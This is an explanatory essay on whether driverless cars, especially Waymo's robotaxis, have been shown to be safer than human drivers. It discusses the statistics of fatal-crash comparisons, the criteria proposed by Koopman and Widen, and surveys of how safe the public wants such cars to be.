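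A fair test of supervised driving would compare crashes of the same severity on the same kinds of road, in cars of similar age. Even then, it would measure the person and the software together. The person may prevent crashes that the software would have caused, or may pay less attention because the software is on. Scanlon and colleagues note that the mere presence of someone who can take over complicates such evaluations. A good record for supervised driving is therefore not evidence that the same software can safely drive alone.

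Tesla's critics can overstate its risk if they rely on crash counts alone. Tesla accounts for most of the crash reports that NHTSA receives about Level 2 systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

Tesla would need to publish the miles its robotaxis drive in each city with nobody supervising from inside the car, along with crash reports that outsiders can match to those miles. Even a fairly small number of miles would be informative. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Austin where Waymo's cars drive. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have about a 4% chance of driving a million miles there without an injury crash.

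## Has it been shown that driverless cars kill fewer people per mile?

This has not been shown yet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes but, at the 2025 American rate, would have caused only about three deaths. Waymo's cars had too few injury crashes for luck to explain. Luck matters much more with deaths, since a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

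### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose a fleet kills r people per mile. If the deaths are independent and r doesn't change, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e⁻ʳⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. After n miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that the fleet's death rate is below

3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death could still have an underlying rate of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the American average.

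In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to the human death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles.

They also asked how far a fleet must drive before anyone can estimate its death rate to within 20%. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause that many.

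Finally, they asked how many miles it would take to show that a fleet is safer than people if it really is 20% safer. If h is the human death rate and r is the fleet's, the answer is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a fleet that is no safer than human drivers to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a safer fleet an 80% chance of passing. If h is 1.09 and r is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 11 billion miles. After 5 billion miles, the safer fleet would have a 50% chance of passing.

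| Miles needed to | Deaths | Time at Waymo's 50 million miles a quarter | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than people's, with no events at all | 275 million | 1.4 years | 3.9 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 44 years | 125 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer than people is safer | 11 billion | 57 years | 161 million |

A larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. If driverless cars killed 80% fewer people per mile than human drivers, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they killed fewer.

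Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. In an email exchange quoted by Chambers in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the software researcher Derek Jones called this figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover that distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a professor of software reliability, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test-driving could justify putting a large fleet on the road. Strigini is right about the purpose of the calculation, though a regulator reviewing a fleet that is already large can use the miles it has driven.

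In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman made a similar estimate when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. At six miles a ride, Waymo would drive 15.6 million miles a year and would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles without a death. Koopman based the estimate on "current deployment rates", but the fleet has since grown, and Waymo now drives 15.6 million miles in about a month. It probably passed 300 million miles in August 2026, about two years after the estimate. By then, however, its cars had been in fatal crashes, so the rule of three no longer applied.

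### Starting with confidence in the car

The rule of three uses only miles and deaths. But a company that has tested its car in simulation and checked its emergency systems has some reason to trust it before it drives on public roads. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used a method they call conservative Bayesian inference to work out how many miles of road testing this prior confidence could save.

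In the main example, an assessor starts out 90% sure that the car kills at most a hundredth as many people per mile as human drivers do. The assessor must also set a limit on how safe any car could be, here one death per quadrillion miles. Many sets of more detailed beliefs fit these two statements, and the method uses the set least favourable to the car.

If nobody has died, the least favourable set gives a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than people and a 10% chance that its death rate is just over the human rate. Those odds are 9 to 1, and the assessor needs 19 to 1 to be 95% sure. Over 69 million miles, the safer car has a 99% chance of killing nobody, compared with 47% for the more dangerous one. A record without deaths is about 2.1 times as likely with the safer car, which raises the odds to about 19 to 1. The assessor therefore needs 69 million miles instead of 275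 million.

The reduction in required miles depends entirely on the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who is only 10% sure that the car is 100 times safer needs 476 million miles, and one who is already 95% sure needs none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately from the driving software. But even a perfectly driven car can be hit while it waits at a red light, so it's hard to see how anyone could be 90% sure that a car in ordinary traffic will be involved in a hundredth as many deaths.

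Conservative Bayesian inference requires many more miles of driving once somebody has died. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a fleet that has caused 43 deaths and asks how many miles it would take to show that its death rate is at least 20% below that of human drivers. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 79 billion miles, which is 12 to 16 times the 5 to 6.4 billion that other statistical methods require.

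A death greatly increases the miles required because a car "at least 100 times safer" could also be nearly perfect. After a death, the least favourable assumption puts the whole 90% probability on a car that kills one person per quadrillion miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so each death strongly favours the only alternative, a car just over the limit. The fleet then has to drive an enormous distance without further deaths to outweigh that evidence. Zhao and colleagues defend this caution on grounds of public safety. But hardly anyone believes that a car must be either nearly perfect or slightly too dangerous, and an assessor who could justify more detailed beliefs would need fewer miles.

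### The fatal crashes so far

At least three fatal crashes have involved Waymo's driverless cars:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** This was the crash at a red light in which a speeding Tesla killed someone in another car. It involved seven vehicles, including an empty Waymo.
- **Tempe, Arizona, 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed the rider.
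- **Dallas, 7 August 2026.** An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, according to Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. The Waymo was in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports.

By these accounts, a Waymo did not start any of the three crashes.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover five cities but not Dallas, where the company opened its service to everyone three days before the crash, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In those five cities, Waymo counts three crashes up to June that killed or seriously injured someone. The San Francisco and Tempe crashes are presumably two of these, so the count could include at most one more fatal crash, though late police reports might add others.

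### Zipper, Piper and the arithmetic

In January 2026 a journalist and a transport writer disagreed about what the first two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars meant. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo had driven about 127 million miles, so two deaths came to one per 64 million miles, which made it look more dangerous than Americans in general, who have about one death per 80 million miles.

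Kelsey Piper replied in *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument. Piper disclosed that her wife works at Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo. She said Zipper had misread the human rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles as one death every 123 million miles, when it means about one every 80 million. The corrected version of Zipper's article gives 80 million.

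Piper's other objection still applies to the corrected article. Zipper divided deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles for human drivers, but by Waymo's miles alone for Waymo, even though both Waymo crashes also involved other vehicles. Counting how often each vehicle is involved in a fatal crash per mile it drives avoids this mismatch. Piper calculated that human drivers are involved in one fatal crash every 56 million miles.

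At that rate, human drivers would have been in 2.3 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. Waymo looked slightly safer, but the difference was far too small to show which was safer. Piper agreed that nobody could draw a strong conclusion from the deaths. But there are plenty of data on less serious crashes, so Piper was right to reject Zipper's conclusion that we don't know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash.

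By June 2026, human drivers would have been in 271.3/56, or about 4.8, fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If the true average is 4.8, the chance of two or fewer is

e⁻⁴·⁸⁴ × (1 + 4.84 + 4.84²/2) ≈ 14%.

The Dallas crash slightly weakens the evidence for an advantage. If Waymo drove another 50 million miles by the end of September, human drivers would be expected to have about 5.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's total mileage, with an 18% chance of having three or fewer.

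Piper's benchmark covers every kind of American road, from rural highways to freeways. It also reflects a death rate of 1.26 per 100 million miles, which had fallen to 1.10 by 2025. The result for June changes a lot with the benchmark:

| Human benchmark | Miles per fatal-crash involvement | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the risk in Piper's figure | 112 million | 2.4 | 56% |
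| Piper's figure, adjusted to the 2025 death rate | 64 million | 4.2 | 21% |
| Piper's figure | 56 million | 4.8 | 14% |
| Twice the risk in Piper's figure | 28 million | 9.7 | 0.4% |

It isn't obvious which row fits the streets where Waymo drives. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that most of those streets have speed limits of 35 mph or less, and that comparing Waymo's driving there with ordinary driving is unfair. Piper answered that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average. Both may be right, since a city can have many crashes per mile even if only a small share of them are deadly. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that companies have an incentive to pick whichever baseline makes them look best.

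Waymo says it has "not enough" miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths in the areas where it drives. It has already published local benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to use them once it calculates that it could probably detect a real difference. Waiting is sensible, because a company that tested its record every quarter and announced the first favourable result would have more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

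The rule of three can be extended to fleets that have had fatal crashes. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Multiplying by 56 million gives the miles needed to be 95% confident that a fleet is in fewer fatal crashes than people are. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives very different answers for an assessor who was 90% sure at the start that the cars were 100 times safer:

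| Fatal crashes so far | Extended rule of three | Conservative Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 million miles | 42 million miles |
| 1 | 266 million | 980 million |
| 2 | 353 million | 1.9 billion |
| 3 | 434 million | 2.8 billion |

Waymo would reach 434 million miles in spring 2027 if it drove 50 million miles a quarter. If it had no more fatal crashes by then, it would pass the less demanding test, at least against Piper's benchmark. Each further fatal crash would add about 80 million miles to the distance needed. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

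### Sharing out a death

In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman prefers to divide each death equally among the vehicles involved, whoever was at fault. One death in a three-vehicle crash adds a third of a death to each vehicle's fleet. The fractions from all fleets add up to the number of people killed, so the result can be compared directly with ordinary deaths per mile.

Waymo's share is 1/7 of a death from San Francisco and 1/3 from Tempe, or about 0.48 in total. That is 84% lower than the roughly 3.0 deaths human drivers would have caused over 271.3 million miles at the 2025 rate. Counting each involvement as one crash gives a reduction of only 59%, because Waymo's two crashes happened to involve many vehicles. If the Dallas crash involved only the SUV and the Waymo, it would add half a death and roughly double Waymo's total, making the reduction by September about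 72%.

In an early comparison using this method, Koopman mistakenly compared 0.47 deaths for Waymo with 0.63 for human drivers and called the two roughly comparable. The 0.63 is the probability that human drivers have at least one fatal crash in 100 million miles, if they average one over that distance. He should have used the average, 1, so Waymo's record looked better than he suggested, though there were still too few deaths to establish a difference.

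Waymo objects that the fractions give more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. It also says that federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so nobody can use them to calculate a complete rate per person.

Some of Waymo's supporters would count only crashes that its cars caused, and they have a reasonable case. A car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid a Tesla approaching at 98 mph, and a count that includes such crashes partly measures how other people drive. Insurance claims already depend on fault, and the cars' sensors often record who did what.

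Koopman gives several arguments against counting only at-fault crashes. A driverless car that brakes unexpectedly could be hit from behind twice as often as a human-driven car and never be legally to blame, but twice as many people would be hurt. Counting only at-fault crashes also gives a company less reason to make its cars avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes. The company usually holds the best evidence and has an interest in blaming someone else, and a court may take years to decide who was at fault. In one crash Koopman describes, a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding oncoming car, and people in both cars were hurt. The company said the other driver was mostly at fault.

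Counting only at-fault crashes would not yet show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers, because the human benchmark would also have to count only the crashes people caused. If people are at fault in half of the fatal crashes they are involved in, as a reader of Koopman's post assumed, they would cause about 2.4 in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo caused none over that distance, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 9% chance of the same record. Koopman would publish figures for both at-fault and total fatal crashes, to show whether a fleet was reducing deaths or only shifting blame to others.

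### Can injuries stand in for deaths?

Because deaths are so rare, Piper relies on data about injuries and airbag deployments. She argues that if Waymo's cars hit far fewer pedestrians and have far fewer serious crashes, we already have good reason to expect fewer deaths.

This is a strong argument. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so its fatal crashes could match theirs only if its injury crashes were more than five times as likely to kill someone. That seems unlikely, especially as almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes.

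Deaths might fall more than injuries. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, and alcohol cannot impair a driverless car. When Waymo simulated the fatal crashes in Chandler with its software in place of the driver who had started each one, the software avoided every crash. That is encouraging but not surprising, since the software only had to avoid repeating a mistake already known to be fatal.

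On the other hand, the crashes a careful car can't avoid may be the deadliest. Waymo's cars rarely cause violent crashes, so a larger share of their violent crashes may involve another driver going at an extreme speed, such as 98 mph. Two of Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death by June seem to have been fatal, a much higher share than expected for human drivers. Three crashes is a very small sample, but it is a reason not to assume that the 95% reduction in serious injuries also holds for deaths.

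We can check this against the three known fatal crashes, using Piper's benchmark and an estimated 321 million miles by the end of September:

| Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes | Expected number | Chance of three or fewer | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5.7 | 18% | 93% |
| 50% lower | 2.9 | 68% | 55% |
| 82% lower, as for all injuries | 1.0 | 98% | 9% |
| 95% lower, as for serious injuries | 0.3 | Over 99% | 0.3% |

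Three fatal crashes would be very surprising if the true reduction in deaths were 95%, but only mildly surprising if it were 82% or zero. We therefore can't tell from the deaths whether Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers or only as safe. The injury record makes a substantial reduction in deaths likely on the streets where Waymo has driven, but it doesn't show how large that reduction is.

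Death rates also depend on the cars' occupants. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers will wear seat belts less often, as studies have found with Uber and Lyft passengers, which would make each crash deadlier. Waymo requires everyone to wear a seat belt. Koopman told Zipper he would expect a robotaxi to harm only a third as many occupants as a taxi, simply because it carries fewer people.

### Freeways and new software

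Waymo leaves freeways out of its published comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. A crash at 65 mph involves about 3.4 times as much energy as one at 35 mph, so a fleet that drove poorly on freeways could have a low overall injury rate and still have a high death rate.

A driverless fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than people without a similar reduction in fatal crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 95 injury crashes on city streets, of which one in 200 is fatal, and 5 on freeways, of which one in 20 is fatal. They would average 0.73 fatal crashes. Over the same miles, a driverless fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes on streets, or 19, but twice as many on freeways, or 10. Its injury crashes are 71% lower in total, but it averages 0.60 fatal crashes, only 18% fewer than people. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in 2026,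 so their record on city streets may not apply to freeways.

Software changes are a more general problem, and Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. If Waymo did this every quarter, each version would drive about 50 million miles. Even if a version had no fatal crashes, the rule of three would show only that its fatal crash rate was less than about 3.4 times that of human drivers. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which might drive 250 million miles a quarter. A version with no fatal crashes over that distance would beat Piper's benchmark. But a version with a fatal crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers would have only about a 45% chance of having no fatal crashes in a quarter.

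Discarding all the earlier miles is probably too strict, since most updates leave most of the software's behaviour unchanged. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old record could count towards a new version. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and an assessor was 90% sure beforehand that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs only another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor's only reason to trust the new version is the belief that it is no worse than the old one.

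The same calculation applies to a new city. Waymo can therefore use its existing record to support an update or an expansion only if it has good evidence that the change hasn't made its cars more dangerous. For a rare fault like the one that made its cars drive past school buses, Waymo would need that evidence before it released the update.

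## Would a lower death rate be enough?

Koopman argues that even if Waymo or a rival eventually shows that its cars kill far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, this wouldn't make them safe enough. He imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight, and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in marked school-zone crossings, hit by speeding driverless cars that have just run red lights.

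Koopman stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. He uses it to show that something can be badly wrong even if total deaths fall by three-quarters. He guesses that headlines about dead schoolchildren would get far more attention than any about the 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks that would be justified.

If every death happens in the same way and at the same kind of place, the company knows what to fix, and it can keep its cars away from school crossings until it has done so. Someone who judges the cars only by total deaths would reply that going back to human drivers means 40,000 deaths, but the company can fix this problem without going back. The case is shocking partly because these deaths would be easy to prevent. If nobody could prevent them, the choice would be much harder, since a return to human driving would mean 30,000 more deaths a year.

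Koopman's example combines several objections. All the deaths fit one pattern, which he calls a risk hot spot. The danger has shifted from people in cars to people on foot, and the cars are breaking the law. He also worries about harm that never appears in crash counts, such as a fire engine stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. He points out that the companies already treat some patterns of harm as especially bad when they advertise that computers don't drive drunk.

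### Moving risk onto pedestrians

In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died on American roads. In the school-crossing example, pedestrian deaths therefore rise by a third while total deaths fall by three-quarters. Koopman also imagines a world in which wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk at all but the risk to pedestrians triples. In round numbers, the cases compare as follows:

| | Pedestrian deaths | Other deaths | Total |
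|---|---|---|---|
| Recent American roads | 7,500 | 32,500 | 40,000 |
| School-crossing example | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Pedestrians' risk triples | 22,500 | 0 | 22,500 |
| Everyone's risk falls by 75% | 1,900 | 8,100 | 10,000 |

The last row has the same total as the school-crossing example, but few people would object to it, because nobody's risk has gone up. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report recommending that no category of road user should face more harm, even if the total falls.

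The best argument for such a rule is that pedestrians bear the extra risk without getting the ride. This argument is weaker for pedestrians who also take robotaxis, since they may be safer overall, and strongest for those who can't afford the cars or are too young to use them alone.

Waymo's results so far show the opposite of a transfer. Its cars have had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. These reductions are slightly larger than the 82% for injury crashes in general. The counts are small, but even the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals are about 84% for pedestrians and 74% for cyclists.

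A fleet could be much safer for pedestrians overall but more dangerous for a small group of them, such as road workers or children getting off school buses. Suppose human drivers would injure three members of some group over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet twice as dangerous to that group would injure six on average, but about 15% of the time it would injure three or fewer. Injury counts therefore can't easily rule out a doubling of risk for a group that small. Since Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, it makes sense to track the risk to these groups separately.

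### Breaking the law

Koopman and Widen argue that a good safety record shouldn't excuse negligent driving. Courts judge a driver on what happened in the particular case, so having saved 1,000 lives doesn't excuse somebody from responsibility for a homicide. A driver with a clean 40-year record is still guilty if he runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. By the same standard, Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer responsible when its software drives negligently.

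This argument is persuasive about who should pay or face punishment, but it doesn't settle whether the cars should be allowed on the road. A hospital that pays damages for a negligent operation doesn't normally have to close. A court could likewise make a robotaxi company pay for a death without ending a service that prevents more deaths than it causes.

Deliberately breaking traffic laws may be unacceptable even if it makes driving safer overall. Tesla once programmed its driver-assistance software to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, until a recall ended the practice. Koopman and Widen imagine a study finding that such rolling stops prevent rear-end crashes and so improve safety overall. They think the public would still see the software as an unreasonable risk, and they say a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it. Other people rely on cars to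 stop at stop signs and can't know that one company has programmed its cars not to.

It is also hard to say how many violations are too many when thousands of cars share the same software. Koopman suggests that the cars should do nothing for which a human driver would lose their licence. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter does about as much driving as 17,000 people. Waymo's first school-bus recall listed 13 known events over about three months. If one person had passed 13 stopped school buses in that time, they would probably have lost their licence, but 13 violations among 17,000 drivers would attract little attention. Koopman admits he has no simple answer, but he doesn't think regulators can ignore reckless driving until it ends in a catastrophe.

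### Harm that crash counts miss

By the end of August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. Nobody had definitively shown that any of them harmed a person. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The Tenderloin is one of the busiest areas in the country for emergency calls, which probably explains much of why so many happened there.

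Very few deaths from delayed help could cancel out a fleet's advantage. Human drivers would have killed about three people over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026, so a fleet 80% less deadly would have saved two or three lives. That benefit would be gone if three patients had died because its stationary cars delayed ambulances. There is no evidence that this has happened. A fair comparison would also have to count the ambulances that human drivers delay.

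### Absence of unreasonable risk

Engineers and regulators often define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a criterion that doesn't depend on the average. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 uses this definition, and under it a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition doesn't include a number, so somebody has to judge each risk.

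In the United States, NHTSA can act against a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. According to Koopman and Widen, the relevant considerations include how useful the product is, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible. In practice, they write, the agency looks for a specific behaviour or design fault that it can link to a pattern of incidents. It has not historically considered whether a vehicle as a whole does more or less harm than human drivers.

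A pattern of crashes is sometimes enough to prompt a recall, even if nobody can reproduce an exact fault. Tesla recalled its driver-assistance software after at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, in which 15 people were injured and one died. The system had let people use it on unsuitable roads and failed to keep their attention on driving. British regulators usually ask whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which also leads them to examine particular risks more than overall rates.

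Positive risk balance, the criterion that the cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, can therefore hold when absence of unreasonable risk does not, and the reverse is also possible:

| | Less harm than human drivers | More harm than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **No unreasonable risk** | Meets both criteria | Every car drives like an average 18-year-old, with no specific fault to fix |
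| **An unreasonable risk** | Far fewer injuries overall, but the cars enter closed freeway lanes | Fails both criteria |

Koopman's fleet of 18-year-old drivers shows why defect law alone is not enough. The death rate would rise, but NHTSA would have no specific fault to justify a recall. By the same criterion, he says, even the most dangerous ordinary car on sale counts as safe enough if nobody can identify what is wrong with it.

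Waymo's 2026 record resembles the lower-left case. California barred its cars from freeways over one behaviour at a time when their reported injury rate was far below that of human drivers.

The two criteria usually lead to the same decision. Suppose that over 10 billion miles, human drivers kill 110 people and a driverless fleet kills 55, five of them because of a single fault. The fleet easily meets the death-rate standard, but the company should still fix the fault, which would reduce the deaths to 50.

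A conflict arises if the fix takes time. Suppose the fleet would drive a billion miles before the company fixed the fault. If the cars keep driving, the fault will cause 0.5 deaths on average. If the regulator grounds them and people drive those miles, there will be 11 deaths instead of 5.5. Grounding the whole fleet would therefore cause 5.5 extra deaths, 11 times as many as the fault. A regulator can avoid most of these extra deaths by banning the cars only from the situations they handle badly, as California did when it left Waymo free to operate on city streets.

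### Several thresholds at once

Koopman and Widen propose that a driverless car should have to meet six criteria, all at the same time:

- It does no more harm overall than human drivers in comparable conditions and similarly equipped vehicles.
- It shifts as little risk as possible between groups, and none onto disadvantaged or vulnerable people.
- It almost never drives negligently, and it is good at avoiding crashes that other people's mistakes would cause.
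- Its developer follows the industry's own safety standards.
- No particular behaviour poses an unreasonable risk.
- The company deals with ethical concerns, which include openness, accountability, and not shifting the blame for the system's failures onto a nearby human, such as a test driver.

Koopman's later list has eight items. It leaves out the general ethical criterion, treats obeying road rules and avoiding negligence separately, and adds that the cars should not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous.

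Koopman borrows the idea of fixed thresholds from Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". A design is acceptable once it is good enough on every count, and a very good result on one count can't make up for a failure on another. Koopman compares this to people in a sealed room, who can't make up for a lack of water with more air.

Koopman says that once a car meets every threshold in the proposal, nobody should hold it back to wait for something better. Requiring a car to meet every threshold fits how we treat human drivers, who can't make up for running red lights by being unusually careful on freeways.

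The thresholds aren't equally clear, though. Researchers can measure an injury rate, and an auditor can check whether a company follows a standard, but it's unclear what would count as passing on ethical concerns. Testing for risk transfer also becomes unreliable if regulators look at many groups. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for every group, and regulators test 20 groups separately. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing the fleet and the tests are independent, the fleet would fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Regulators could reduce this problem by choosing a few vulnerable groups to test in advance.

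### What the extra conditions cost

Each further condition can delay cars that would save lives. Goodall's example shows how to weigh this. Suppose that a fleet would save 1,000 occupants a year and kill 100 extra pedestrians, and that the company could remove the danger to pedestrians with a year's work. Over ten years, the choices compare like this:

| | Lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Launch now and fix the problem within a year | 9,900 |
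| Wait a year, fix the problem, then launch | 9,000 |
| Launch now and never fix the problem | 9,000 |

Launching now is clearly best if the company will fix the problem just as quickly with its cars on the road. If it would never fix the problem after launching, waiting saves as many lives as launching now and leaves no pedestrian worse off. The case for a strict threshold therefore depends partly on whether companies fix problems without one. Someone who thinks it is wrong to put the 100 pedestrians at risk would support the threshold even if more people died as a result.

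Public health authorities usually accept rare harms for a large average benefit, as when they recommend vaccines that occasionally cause serious reactions. In the 1990s, American airbags killed some children and small adults while saving far more people. Regulators kept requiring airbags because of the overall benefit, but had carmakers redesign them to address the specific fault.

Piper, writing in The Argument, applies this reasoning to Waymo. When critics point out that the cars do dangerous things no person would do, such as driving into a flood, she asks how often that happens compared with how often the cars do safe things that people wouldn't. She worries that many people will die if policymakers act as if the safety evidence were more uncertain than it is.

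Koopman argues against relying on averages partly because he predicts the public won't accept them, and partly because he thinks the public would be right. The public might reject them out of prejudice, which would be a practical problem for companies but not a reason to think the cars are unsafe. His moral claim is most convincing where a company could remove a known danger at reasonable cost or where the cars make some group worse off. It is a much weaker reason to reject a fleet that harms fewer people in every group and whose owner promptly fixes its faults.

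### How safe do people want driverless cars to be?

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, half of the 1,745 participants stated how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about an Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the level at which RAND's early-deployment policy would have allowed sales.

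The participants also estimated what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer.

The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* concludes that the public would have no interest in a car that prevented 30% of crashes, because most people wrongly think they already drive better than that. But many of them may be nearly right, because drunk drivers make the average worse. In the earlier invented example, sober drivers were 29% safer than average, so a sober driver could reasonably see little benefit in a car 30% safer than average.

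Shariff and colleagues' second study avoids this difficulty because its 896 participants ranked themselves against other drivers, and only half of all drivers can be in the safer half. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, so many participants must have been wrong. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most drivers in an online US sample would ride in a self-driving car, buy one or even allow them on public roads only if the cars were safer than the drivers believed themselves to be.

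A good driver is sensible to decline a ride in a robotaxi that is only as safe as the average human driver. Wanting to keep it off the road is less sensible, because it might replace someone who drives much worse than she does.

Overconfidence doesn't seem to fully explain why people demand so much safety from driverless cars. In their third study, with 1,925 online workers, Shariff and colleagues told half the participants that most people overrate their own driving. These participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd in the other group. They were also willing to ride with less safe human drivers, but their requirements for driverless cars didn't differ significantly from the other group's. Overall, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The study ran in May 2018, two months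 after the Uber crash in Tempe, which may have raised their demands.

People also seem to resent harm from things that are supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, the vaccine they preferred would leave 200 unprotected, while the other would leave 100 unprotected and harm one. Their choice makes sense only if that one harm is worse than leaving 100 more people unprotected. A company that sells its cars as lifesavers may provoke the same reaction when one kills somebody.

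Liu, Wang and Vincent (*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*) estimated how much safer people want self-driving cars to be without asking them directly. They used a method introduced in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) and surveyed 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China. Some participants judged human driving and others judged self-driving cars. Each saw a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether each risk was acceptable. The researchers then compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group would accept.

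Participants in South Korea wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones in terms of deaths and 4.0 times as safe in terms of injuries. In China the figures were 4.7 and 2.4. But the participants didn't find the risk of human driving acceptable either. Half of the Koreans would accept no more than one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, while the actual rate was 8.5. People may therefore go on living with a risk they call unacceptable if they need the benefits that come with it.

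An 82% reduction in injury crashes makes Waymo's cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers by that measure, which is better than either group wanted. Nobody has shown an equal reduction in deaths. Koopman and Widen cite an earlier estimate that a risk would need to be a hundred times lower to be broadly acceptable. Reaching that level may be impossible while the cars share the road with human drivers.

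Recent surveys still find little enthusiasm among Americans for riding in driverless cars. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In a YouGov poll of 1,002 adults from August 2025, 78% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal, and 9% a driverless one. An AAA survey found that 13% of drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). The survey sampled only 888 people, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, so some of that rise could be chance.

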